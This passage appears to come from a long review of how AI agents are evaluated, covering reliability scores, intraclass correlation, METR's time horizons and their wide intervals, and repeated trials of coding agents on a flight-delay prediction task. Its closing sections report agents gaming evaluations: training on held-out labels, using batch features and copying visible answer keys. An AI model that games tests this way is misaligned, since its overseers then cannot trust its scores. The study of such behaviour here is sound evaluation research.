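| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Whether the result repeats, whether the agent takes the same kinds of action, whether it takes them in the same order, and how much its cost and time vary |
| Robustness | Made tools fail at random, changed data formats, or reworded the request | Accuracy under each kind of change divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
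| Predictability | Asked the agent afterwards how confident it was | Whether confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether successes get higher confidence than failures (discrimination), and the average squared error of the confidence (the Brier score) |
| Safety | Had a language model check transcripts against a list of rules | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are |

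The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic failure.

A task's consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is its observed success rate. The score is 1 if every attempt has the same result and 0 if half succeed. The steady agent would score 1, and the variable agent would score 0.36 over many runs but about 0.49 on average over five, because a small sample tends to understate the variation.

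The preprint used a different formula, which scored a task zero unless all five results were identical. *New Paper*, a blog post on the preprint by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gave a consistency range of 30 to 75 percent, which was therefore in effect the share of tasks with five identical results. With the corrected formula, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows scores from 0.55 to 0.87. Adjusted for the small number of runs, these scores imply that two attempts at the same task would give different results on about 8 percent of tasks for the most consistent agent and about 28 percent for the least consistent.

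Agents usually coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the request was reworded. They tended to choose similar actions on each run but in a different order. Calibration improved in newer models, while discrimination improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA. The most accurate agent on the tracker, with 80 percent accuracy, scored only 0.54 for discrimination, where 0.5 is chance, so its stated confidence would hardly help a company decide which conversations to pass to staff. Newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

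### Whether reliability is falling behind accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. On τ-bench, reliability rose moderately. On GAIA it barely rose, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

The tracker's figures support a weaker version of this conclusion. Across its 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of 0.92, so more accurate agents are generally more reliable. But accuracy ranges from 17 to 80 percent, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Each additional 10 percentage points of accuracy is associated with about 0.026 more reliability.

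The slope is small partly because of how the score is calculated. Robustness, which makes up a third of the overall score, compares an agent with its own normal accuracy, so even the least accurate agent scores 0.92 and has little room to improve. Predictability uses a Brier-based score, which equals accuracy for an agent that always claims to be certain. Such an agent's score rises with its accuracy even if it gets no better at recognising its failures. On the tracker, the correlation between predictability and accuracy is 0.93. The individual measures are therefore better evidence than the trend in the overall score.

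An outside reviewer of the preprint, writing on the public research review site PREreview, questions the equal weights, since a bank would care far more about a wrong payment than about uneven running costs. The reviewer also asks whether some dimensions overlap and so count the same property twice. The reviewer doubts that a model's own confidence rating is a good measure of uncertainty, because the wording of the question can change the rating, and notes that the reliability of the language model judging severity is unknown. Rabanser and colleagues accept that they could have chosen other measures, but say they fixed the list before running the experiments so that the results could not influence it.

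If reliability kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 100 percent in about three years, but in their blog post they expect progress to slow because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability is as hard as the last. They also think unpredictable failures will stop mattering in high-stakes unattended work only when accuracy reaches 99.9 to 99.999 percent. That is far above the 50 and 80 percent success levels that the research group METR uses for its time horizons. Both judgments are reasonable, but the experiments don't test them.

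The benchmarks limit the study's precision. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the main results use only the other 26. For an agent that always solves the same tasks, a score of 80 percent on 26 tasks has a standard error of 7.8 points, however many times the evaluator repeats them. The Princeton team found that the agents were noticeably better calibrated on the corrected set than on the full one, because a wrong answer key makes a correct, confident agent look overconfident.

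In GAIA, agents could reach the answers through a file in their working directory or through copies of the benchmark on the web. The team closed these routes for the final version. They also set the temperature to zero where they could, which they say may overstate the reliability of agents that work best at a higher setting. In the Stockholm experiment on SWE-bench Verified, however, a temperature of zero did not make coding agents more consistent.

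### How much of the variation comes from the tasks

A single statistic can place an agent between the steady and the variable extremes. The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, is

ICC = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance between attempts at the same task)

The steady agent has an ICC of 1 because its results vary only between tasks. The variable agent has an ICC of 0 because it has the same chance of success on every task, so all the variation in its results is due to luck. The ρ for tasks that share a source is the same kind of ratio, with sources in place of tasks.

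Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* that evaluators report the ICC next to accuracy. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each GAIA question. The last column below, calculated from their variances, gives the chance that two attempts at the same question get different scores.

| GAIA level | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Two attempts disagree |
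|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 16% |
| 1 (easiest) | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 11% |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.66 | 12% |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 13% |
| 3 (hardest) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 9% |
| 3 (hardest) | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 19% |

The last column suggests that GPT-5 is less consistent than GPT-4o on level 3, although Mustahsan and colleagues read its higher ICC there as a sign that it is more consistent. GPT-5's results changed twice as often. GPT-4o's results rarely changed because it failed nearly every attempt, and its few successes were largely luck. GPT-5 has a higher ICC because it also solves some questions dependably and fails others dependably, which greatly increases the variance between tasks. The ICC is the share of the total variation that lies between tasks, so the variance between attempts at the same task is a better measure for a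 company that wants to know how often an agent will contradict itself.

They also argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC rises too. That seems too strict, because an agent can become more accurate and less consistent at the same time. On 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents, GPT-4o with search scored 64 percent with an ICC of 0.74, while GPT-5 with search scored 77 percent with an ICC of 0.50. GPT-5 was less consistent on these questions, but whether its lead in accuracy is real depends on the standard error of the difference.

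Mustahsan and colleagues recommend measuring the ICC with 8 to 16 attempts per structured task and at least 32 per complex reasoning task. With fewer attempts, their estimates were too high. GPT-5's estimated ICC on level 3 was 0.69 with two attempts, 0.64 with eight and 0.63 with 64.

Much of this drift comes from the paper's formula, which treats the variance of the tasks' average results as the variance between tasks. Those averages still contain some luck, especially when there are few attempts. For GPT-5, that luck alone would raise the two-attempt estimate to 0.69. The standard correction subtracts the variance due to luck, so evaluators who apply it may need fewer attempts than the paper recommends, though two or three per task would still give an imprecise estimate on a small benchmark.

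If the aim is only to estimate average accuracy, it is better to use a fixed budget for more tasks than for more attempts per task. In one example, 100 tasks with four attempts each give a standard error 68 percent lower than ten tasks with 40 attempts each.

### Where an agent's instability lies

An ICC summarizes a whole benchmark, but often only some of its tasks are unstable. *AgentLens*, which borrows τ-bench's simulated users for coding work, gives pass counts for each scenario. It has 16 scenarios, each with a neutral user and a mildly hostile one. In the five repeated runs of GLM-5.1 described earlier, half of the 32 combinations passed in some runs and failed in others. Three of those passed once, five passed twice, four passed three times and four passed four times.

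The average pass rate was 72.5 percent, but only 47 percent of the 32 combinations passed all five runs (pass^5), while 97 percent passed at least one (pass@5). If every combination had a 72.5 percent chance of passing, only about six would have passed every time instead of 15, so the differences between them are real. The corrected intraclass correlation (ICC) is about 0.37, which means that nearly two thirds of the variation in single results came from luck. All the observed luck was in the 16 combinations with mixed results. Some of the 15 that always passed may also be slightly unstable, since a combination with a 90 percent chance of passing will pass five times in a row 59 percent of the time.

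This instability barely shows in the benchmark's headline score, a quality index that averages the pass rate with five scores from a language-model judge. The index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points on a 100-point scale, and AgentLens cites this as a sign that the benchmark is stable despite its small size. But the scenario counts imply a standard deviation of about 6 points for the pass rate alone, if the scenarios vary independently. The index varies less because the pass rate makes up only a sixth of it.

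Developers who know which scenarios are unstable can compare a passing and a failing attempt at the same scenario to find where the agent went wrong. If the other 16 scenarios really are stable, developers can also halve the run-to-run variance by doubling the attempts at only the unstable ones, which takes half as many extra attempts as repeating everything.

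## METR's time horizon and its wide intervals

A pass rate depends on how hard the tasks are, so 60 percent on one benchmark may be a greater achievement than 80 percent on another. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, addresses this by measuring an agent's ability by how long tasks take humans. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and 22 colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the time humans typically need for tasks that the agent completes with a 50 percent success rate. The best models of early 2025 had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

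People arguing about how fast AI is improving now routinely cite METR's chart of models' time horizons against their release dates. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes one group of forecasters calling the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". But every point on the chart is a statistical estimate, and for the strongest models it can be off by more than a factor of two in either direction.

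The horizon describes task difficulty, but people often mistake it for how long an agent can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

### From test results to a task length

The January 2026 version of METR's task suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Software grades each attempt as pass or fail.

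To get a human time for a task, METR first pays skilled professionals to do it as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. When METR has no reliable human times for a task, an expert or researcher estimates the time. The people METR hires have no background in the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours and someone who already knew the code less.

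The agent then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight. Reviewers look for attempts that passed by exploiting the grading software, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the task's human time, and METR chooses h and β to fit the agent's results as well as possible. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t. When t equals h, the chance is 50 percent, so h is the 50 percent horizon. The steepness β determines how quickly success falls off on longer tasks, and it gives the 80 percent horizon:

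80 percent horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, h was about 12 hours and the 80 percent horizon about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. The curve is therefore shallow. It predicts 81 percent success on one-hour tasks, 50 percent on 12-hour tasks and 40 percent on 24-hour tasks.

Both horizons come from one curve with two parameters, so the 80 percent figure is not an independent measurement. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the 2025 paper, pointed out for METR in January 2026 that better results on hard tasks can even lower the 80 percent horizon, because they flatten the curve. Kwa thinks measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2 percent of the tasks were impossible to pass, every model's 99 percent horizon would come out as zero.

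An agent's odds of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50 percent horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How resampling gives the interval

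METR computes its confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. The 228 tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. The software draws families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others drop out. It then draws tasks within each chosen family, and attempts within each chosen task, in the same way. It fits a new curve to the resampled results and records where the curve crosses 50 percent. It repeats this process many times, and the interval covers the middle 95 percent of the crossing points.

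Resampling whole task families accounts for the correlation between similar tasks. The choice of tasks affects the interval much more than luck does, as the GPT-5 example shows. If the agent has a 50 percent chance of success on every task in the mixed third, the variance between tasks is 1/6, and the variance from luck is 1/12 for a single attempt or 1/72 after averaging six. With six attempts, about 92 percent of the variance comes from the choice of tasks, so running the agent more often would barely narrow the interval.

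In late 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa stressed that METR means those error bars literally, and could not say whether the true value was closer to 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

Even this interval leaves out errors in the human times and in the shape of the curve, and it applies to one set-up. When METR moved to different evaluation software, it reran five models on the original tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR (2026) found that o3 and GPT-4o had done significantly better in the old software, though all the new horizons were within the old intervals.

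### Why intervals widen as the tasks run out

To estimate the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent fails. As models improve, fewer such tasks remain, and the benchmark approaches saturation. METR's January 2026 release slowed this by adding 73 tasks and removing 15, which left 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, up from 14.

| Model | Horizon in minutes, 170 tasks | Horizon in minutes, 228 tasks |
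|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

On the old suite, the upper end of the interval was 1.7 times the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4.4 times for Opus 4.5. The new tasks brought Opus 4.5's ratio down to 2.3.

The improvement did not last. Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5, and METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) attributes the wide interval to saturation. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved all but five of them at least some of the time.

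The upper end of 66 hours is more than twice the length of the longest task. If a resample omits most of the tasks that Opus 4.6 fails, the curve fitted to it crosses 50 percent at a length where METR has no data. There are plenty of tasks with lengths near the lower end, so the interval extends much further upwards than downwards.

The shallow curve makes this worse. With a β of 0.6, a 10-point error in the success rate on long tasks changes the horizon by about a factor of two. If the slope stayed the same, horizons of 5.3 and 66 hours would correspond to success rates of 38 and 73 percent on 12-hour tasks. A simple pass rate from 31 independent tasks would have an interval about that wide. The uncertainty in the success rate is therefore normal for so few long tasks, but it looks much larger when converted into hours.

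In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing suite. The interval for Opus 4.6, released three months earlier, includes 16 hours.

### The 2026 correction and the shape of the curve

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had included regularization, a penalty that favored shallow curves. For a strong model, most of the data lie on the left side of the curve, where the model usually succeeds. Flattening the curve there moves the 50 percent crossing to the right, which lengthens the estimated horizon. For weak models, the penalty had tended to shorten it. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent.

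Alexander Barry then tested other choices in the METR post *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The oddest result came from changing Opus 4.6's data so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed data are strictly better than its real performance. The logistic curve assigns almost no probability to failure on very short tasks, so a few careless failures in the real data make the whole curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50 percent later.

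Fitting reasonable alternative curves lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raised their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. Barry compared the curves by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting its results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, which suggests that METR's suite is too small to estimate a separate slope for each model.

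A few tasks can also change the estimate substantially. About 15 percent of the suite is public, and leaving out the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a handful of machine learning research tasks, including one that Opus 4.6 passed on every attempt after Opus 4.5 had always failed it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the drop is just noise from estimating with few tasks.

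Barry replies to critics of the modelling that the alternatives mostly stay within the published intervals, and that the choice of tasks is a larger source of error. This is a fair defence of the intervals, but most of the alternatives lowered the 50 percent horizon, so the headline figure for Opus 4.6 was probably too high.

### The November 2026 update

METR published new measurements on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results with robustness checks and an appendix on estimating task difficulty. The full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that should take humans far longer than those in the old suite, as well as more open-ended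 ones.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures fit the earlier data, since a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 would reach 40 hours in a little over six months at that rate. A factor-of-two error, common in the earlier estimates, would put a 40-hour horizon anywhere between 20 and 80 hours.

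The models did worse on work that calls for judgment. In one test they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another they did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the Princeton reliability study, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

These results apply to tasks that METR can grade automatically. AI companies use reinforcement learning to train models on problems whose answers software can check, and Kwa had warned in January that any automatically graded task can also be used for this training. A time horizon measured on such tasks may therefore overstate what the model can do on tasks that are harder to check.

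The measure is also harder to define for longer tasks. METR does not count a thousand one-hour math problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. Cotra argues that most software projects lasting months are partly like this. Debugging a single failure is hard to divide among several people, but in a month's work on a website, one person can work on the checkout page while another works on inventory. If agents can divide a large project well enough, an 80-hour horizon might let them make progress on work of any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project that cleanly might take two months.

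### Uncertain human times

Critics have also questioned METR's figures for how long the tasks take people. METR relied on estimates for 29 percent of the 228 tasks because it had no usable measurements. Measurements are scarcest for the long tasks, which matter most for new models. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of at least eight hours.

Barry estimated the size of the errors from tasks that had either several human completion times or both a completion time and an estimate. About 80 percent of times from single attempts were within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80 percent of estimates were within a factor of four. The geometric mean of four successful attempts would usually be within a factor of about 1.6.

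Errors in the human times make strong models' horizons too long, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times are too high. Barry tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the human times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. This cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 36 percent, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but the correction is rough, and Barry could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 percent. A simpler check, which capped every task at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15 percent.

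*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. The confidence intervals widened by only 14 percent, because independent errors on many tasks largely average out. But if all of METR's human times were off in the same direction by as much as individual people typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

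METR also leaves out failed human attempts. Someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take more than six hours, and counting such attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Kwa had already explained that METR excluded them because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Both positions are reasonable, and a compromise would need a record of why each person stopped. This correction goes in the opposite direction from Barry's, so making only one of them could produce a figure further from the truth than METR's original.

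### Whether human time measures difficulty for AI

Even if we knew exactly how long a task takes humans, that would not determine how hard it is for an AI agent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models. Like CAISI's, their statistical model gives each task a difficulty and each AI an ability. It also estimates how difficulty rises with human time, whereas METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty.

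That assumption holds fairly well across most of the range, but not between 2 and 30 minutes. There the curve is nearly flat, so a task that takes a person half an hour is barely harder for an AI than one that takes two minutes. Improving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore requires much less added ability than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

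Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on task families they had left out of the fitting. Their estimates predicted success better than METR's on all 12 of their measures, though most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these models, the new horizon fell outside METR's original interval. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the flat region is not a reason to revise the horizon of a model like Opus 4.6.

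They also found that in 83 percent of cases, a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. METR's curves would predict about 60 percent if the attempts were independent. The gap is large because the time a task takes humans doesn't capture much of what makes it easy or hard for a particular model, as the GPT-5 example suggests. METR's intervals allow for this by resampling whole tasks, but a buyer can't tell from a task's length alone whether the agent will solve it.

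METR accepts much of this criticism. Barry calls human time a very imperfect proxy for difficulty. Kwa had recommended a more flexible curve for benchmarks with enough tasks, but said METR's benchmark had too few to fit many more parameters. Nguyen and Fithian partly overcame the lack of tasks by fitting one flexible curve for all the models together.

Their warning about longer tasks is harder to answer. The roughly straight relationship seen up to 30 hours may not continue for tasks of weeks or months. Another flat stretch would make horizons rise sharply with little gain in ability, and a steep one would make real progress look slow. METR would need results on many tasks of those lengths to find out.

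The link between how long a task takes humans and whether AI agents succeed at it can also fail in other kinds of work. METR found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and that human time hardly predicted success on video understanding tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) contrasts extrapolated METR horizons with much shorter ones from work inside OpenAI and Google.

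### Why trends are firmer than single values

Many of these errors affect all models alike. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the ratio between any two horizons would still be correct. Because the chart's vertical axis is logarithmic, the error would move the whole line up without changing its slope, which determines the doubling time.

Sampling error is partly shared too, because the models attempt the same tasks. Kwa says error bars are therefore a bit smaller for comparisons between models than for single models. METR's published intervals don't show this, because its software resamples the tasks separately for each model. Using the same resampled tasks for both models and recording the ratio of their horizons each time would give a paired interval for that ratio. Kwa still sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10 or 20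 percent ahead of the previous best.

The trend is even more certain because horizons have grown so much. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. Thirty-five months later, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. That is 7.7 doublings, or one every 4.6 months. If the figure for Opus 4.6 were wrong by a factor of two, the model's horizon would be 6 or 24 hours, but the doubling time would still be between 4.0 and 5.2 months.

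ErnestScribbler's reanalysis reached a similar conclusion, with the doubling time changing by less than 10 percent in every variation. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend either. When they plotted their estimates of each model's ability directly and rescaled them, the points almost exactly matched METR's horizons.

Errors that differ between models can still change the slope. METR's larger suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. A shorter period contains fewer doublings, so the same errors have a larger effect on its trend.

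Long tasks are the most likely source of such an error, because METR estimated most of their times and these tasks mainly affect the results for recent models. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with the point that if those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler suggests that more skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons are growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

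## Choosing an agent for one team's own task

Time horizons and pass rates summarise results over many tasks, but a team with one task needs to know how good the agent's result will be on that task and how much it would change if the same agent tried again. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied this by having coding agents attempt a single machine-learning task 584 times.

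### The flight-delay task

The agent receives a working program that trains a classifier to predict which US flights will depart at least 15 minutes late. The classifier uses eight facts about each flight, including the airline, route and departure time. The agent edits the program to improve the predictions. It has 100,000 flights from 2005 for training and another 100,000 from 2006, with the answers included, for checking its progress. It can run 40 experiments. When it stops, scoring software tests its final program on a million other flights from 2006 that no agent sees.

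The score is the AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen late flight as more likely to be late than a randomly chosen punctual one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and the starting program scores 0.7148. With a million test flights, the score's standard error is about 0.0005, and in the researchers' checks, retraining the same program changed the score by at most about 0.0002. Larger differences between attempts therefore come from the programs the agents wrote.

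A broad study tested six harnesses on six hosted models in 116 attempts, usually three per pairing. A deeper study tested three of the harnesses (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) on two models, with 52 attempts per pairing. The researchers then made 52 attempts with each harness on GLM-5.3, a larger relative of one of those two models.

| Harness and model | Attempts within the rules, of 52 | Average AUC | Median AUC, best of three | List price per attempt |
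|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi, GLM-5.3 Flash | 52 | 0.7361 | 0.7460 | $0.45 |
| Hermes, GLM-5.3 Flash | 47 | 0.7379 | 0.7461 | $0.83 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 Flash | 51 | 0.7400 | 0.7486 | $0.58 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 52 | 0.7403 | 0.7488 | $0.78 |
| Hermes, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 49 | 0.7441 | 0.7535 | $1.34 |
| pi, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 51 | 0.7456 | 0.7567 | $0.63 |
| Hermes, GLM-5.3 | 47 | 0.7446 | 0.7537 | $10.67 |
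| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 | 50 | 0.7455 | 0.7563 | $9.13 |
| pi, GLM-5.3 | 47 | 0.7513 | 0.7594 | $8.61 |

### Ranking the pairings

The average scores of the first six pairings differ by at most 0.0095. The standard deviation between attempts by a single pairing was typically 0.0107, so if a team tries each pairing once, the differences it sees will mostly be due to luck.

Three attempts per agent are not much better. On DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, pi's average was 0.0053 above OpenCode's. With three attempts each, the standard error of that difference is about 0.0091, so OpenCode should come out ahead about 28 percent of the time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared every possible draw of three attempts from their actual results and found that the weaker of two agents running the same model came out ahead in 28 to 44 percent of comparisons.

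The rule of sixteen gives the number of attempts a reliable comparison needs. For the widest gap among the six pairings, it is 16 × 0.0107²/0.0095², or about 20 attempts with each pairing. Those two pairings differ in both harness and model. The widest gap between two harnesses on one model was 0.0067 on GLM-5.3 (about 39 attempts per harness), 0.0053 on DeepSeek 4.1 Flash (about 66) and 0.0039 on GLM-5.3 Flash (about 113).

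Even these counts are probably too low, because the researchers chose the gaps after seeing the data, and the largest of several noisy gaps tends to be an overestimate. An average of 52 attempts has a standard error of about 0.0015. Three equally good harnesses would therefore show a gap of about 0.0025 between best and worst by chance, which is not far below the 0.0039 gap observed on GLM-5.3 Flash. If the true gap is half the observed one, the comparison needs four times as many attempts. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka advise teams to plan for the smallest difference that would change their decision.

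The broad study shows how harnesses compare over the usual three attempts. On four of the six models, the gap between the best and worst harness averages was 1.0 to 1.3 times the typical gap between a single harness's best and worst attempts. If all six harnesses were identical, this ratio would be about 0.9. The ratio was higher on the other two models because one harness had used little of its computing allowance.

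Computing time also predicted the score among attempts by the same pairing, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Forcing an agent to compute more might not help, though, since agents may keep computing longer when their search is already going well.

### Getting a good result without a ranking

A team that only wants a good classifier can make several attempts, discard any that broke the rules, and keep the program that scores best on the labelled 2006 flights. With three attempts, the median AUC on the hidden flights was 0.0081 higher than with one (95 percent interval 0.0063 to 0.0098). That difference is larger than the widest gap between two harnesses on any of the three models. The gain over one attempt was 0.0114 with five attempts and 0.0136 with ten.

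Making more attempts helps mostly by protecting against a bad one. Going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th percentile of the delivered score by 0.0240 and the 95th percentile by only 0.0076.

Reporting the best of ten benchmark runs is misleading, but keeping the best of ten programs is reasonable because the team uses the program itself, which stays just as good even if luck produced it. The team does need a score accurate enough to identify the better programs. In this task, the visible and hidden 2006 scores ranked a pairing's attempts almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99.

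A few extra attempts can also make up for a poor choice of pairing. Three attempts with pi on GLM-5.3 Flash, the pairing with the lowest average, gave a median of 0.7460, almost the same as the 0.7462 from a single attempt with pi on DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, the best of the original six. The three attempts cost about twice as much as the single one, but a team doesn't need dozens of trials to find out that the extra attempts are worth making.

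The researchers defined this selection method after scoring all the attempts, so the exact gains should be checked on new data. The basic result is hard to doubt, because attempts vary a lot and the score ranks them accurately.

### Why the better model often loses

Averaged over the three harnesses, with about 150 attempts per model, GLM-5.3 scored 0.0091 higher than GLM-5.3 Flash (95 percent interval 0.0066 to 0.0115), a lead of 7.1 standard errors. But if a team tries each model once, the smaller model, Flash, scores higher 28 percent of the time.

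The difference between two single attempts has a standard deviation of about 0.0107 × √2, or 0.015, so the larger model's average lead is 0.6 standard deviations. If the differences are normally distributed, the smaller model would come out ahead in about 27 percent of single-attempt comparisons. Averaging 150 attempts reduces the random variation by a factor of about 12 and leaves the average lead unchanged. By the planning rule, detecting that lead takes 21 attempts per model.

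The two sets of attempts took place a day apart, but a change by the hosting company in between is unlikely to explain the result. The broad study had run both models on the same day with the same three harnesses and found a lead of 0.0075 from eight and nine attempts.

The gain also depended on the harness. It was 0.0152 in pi, 0.0067 in Hermes and 0.0055 in OpenCode. Pi's larger gain remained significant after correction for the three possible comparisons, although the researchers had not planned to look for it. Hardy and colleagues count such a fit between model and harness as signal when the aim is to choose a system to deploy, and as error when the aim is to rank models. A team choosing an agent for its own task has the first aim, so it should test the pairing it intends to use.

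### Rule-breaking among the top scores

Ten of the 312 attempts in the six-pairing study broke the task's data rules. Five added the labelled 2006 flights to the training data. The other five calculated features from the batch of flights the classifier had to score, so each prediction depended on which other flights were in the batch. The seven highest scores in the study all came from these ten attempts. The highest was 0.8293, and the best attempt within the rules scored 0.7695.

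Removing the ten rule-breaking attempts barely changes the comparison of pairings, whose averages span 0.0098 with them and 0.0095 without. Removing them matters much more to a team that picks a winner by score. Only 3 percent of the 312 attempts broke a rule, but a team that drew ten at random and kept the highest-scoring one would choose a rule-breaking program at least 20 percent of the time, and more often if it drew more attempts.

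Testing on the hidden flights did not reveal the problem. No agent saw those flights, and the programs trained on 2006 labels really did predict other 2006 flights better, perhaps because they had more recent data. A team may still be unable to accept the gain, for instance because labelled flights used for training can no longer provide a fair check of the program.

A hidden test does catch cruder shortcuts. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, gave 13 coding agents 34 machine-learning tasks in which the agents could read the evaluation answers. After each round, the agents received their score and a request to improve it. In 403 of 1,326 attempts, they exploited the answers, mostly by copying them into their predictions or training on them. In a preliminary experiment, every attempt reached 100 percent accuracy on the visible data, while average accuracy on hidden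 data stayed near 81 percent.

Agents that performed better on hidden data also exploited the answers more often, so moving to a stronger agent may not solve the problem. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, explicitly telling agents not to exploit the answers reduced the practice from 100 to 8.3 percent of attempts. The flight-delay instructions stated what each file was for but contained no such warning. Violations were still much rarer there, perhaps because the instructions put no repeated pressure on the agent.

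Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used software to trace both kinds of violation in every delivered program, then had Claude read the flagged code and draft the verdicts, for which they take responsibility. A simpler screen for programs that scored much better on the visible flights than on the hidden ones would have excluded two legitimate attempts and missed two that trained on the labels. Even the full check would miss kinds of violation that nobody had thought to trace. Preventing violations is safer where possible. A team can keep the evaluation answers on a separate server that returns only a score, and test whether a prediction changes when the other rows in the batch change.

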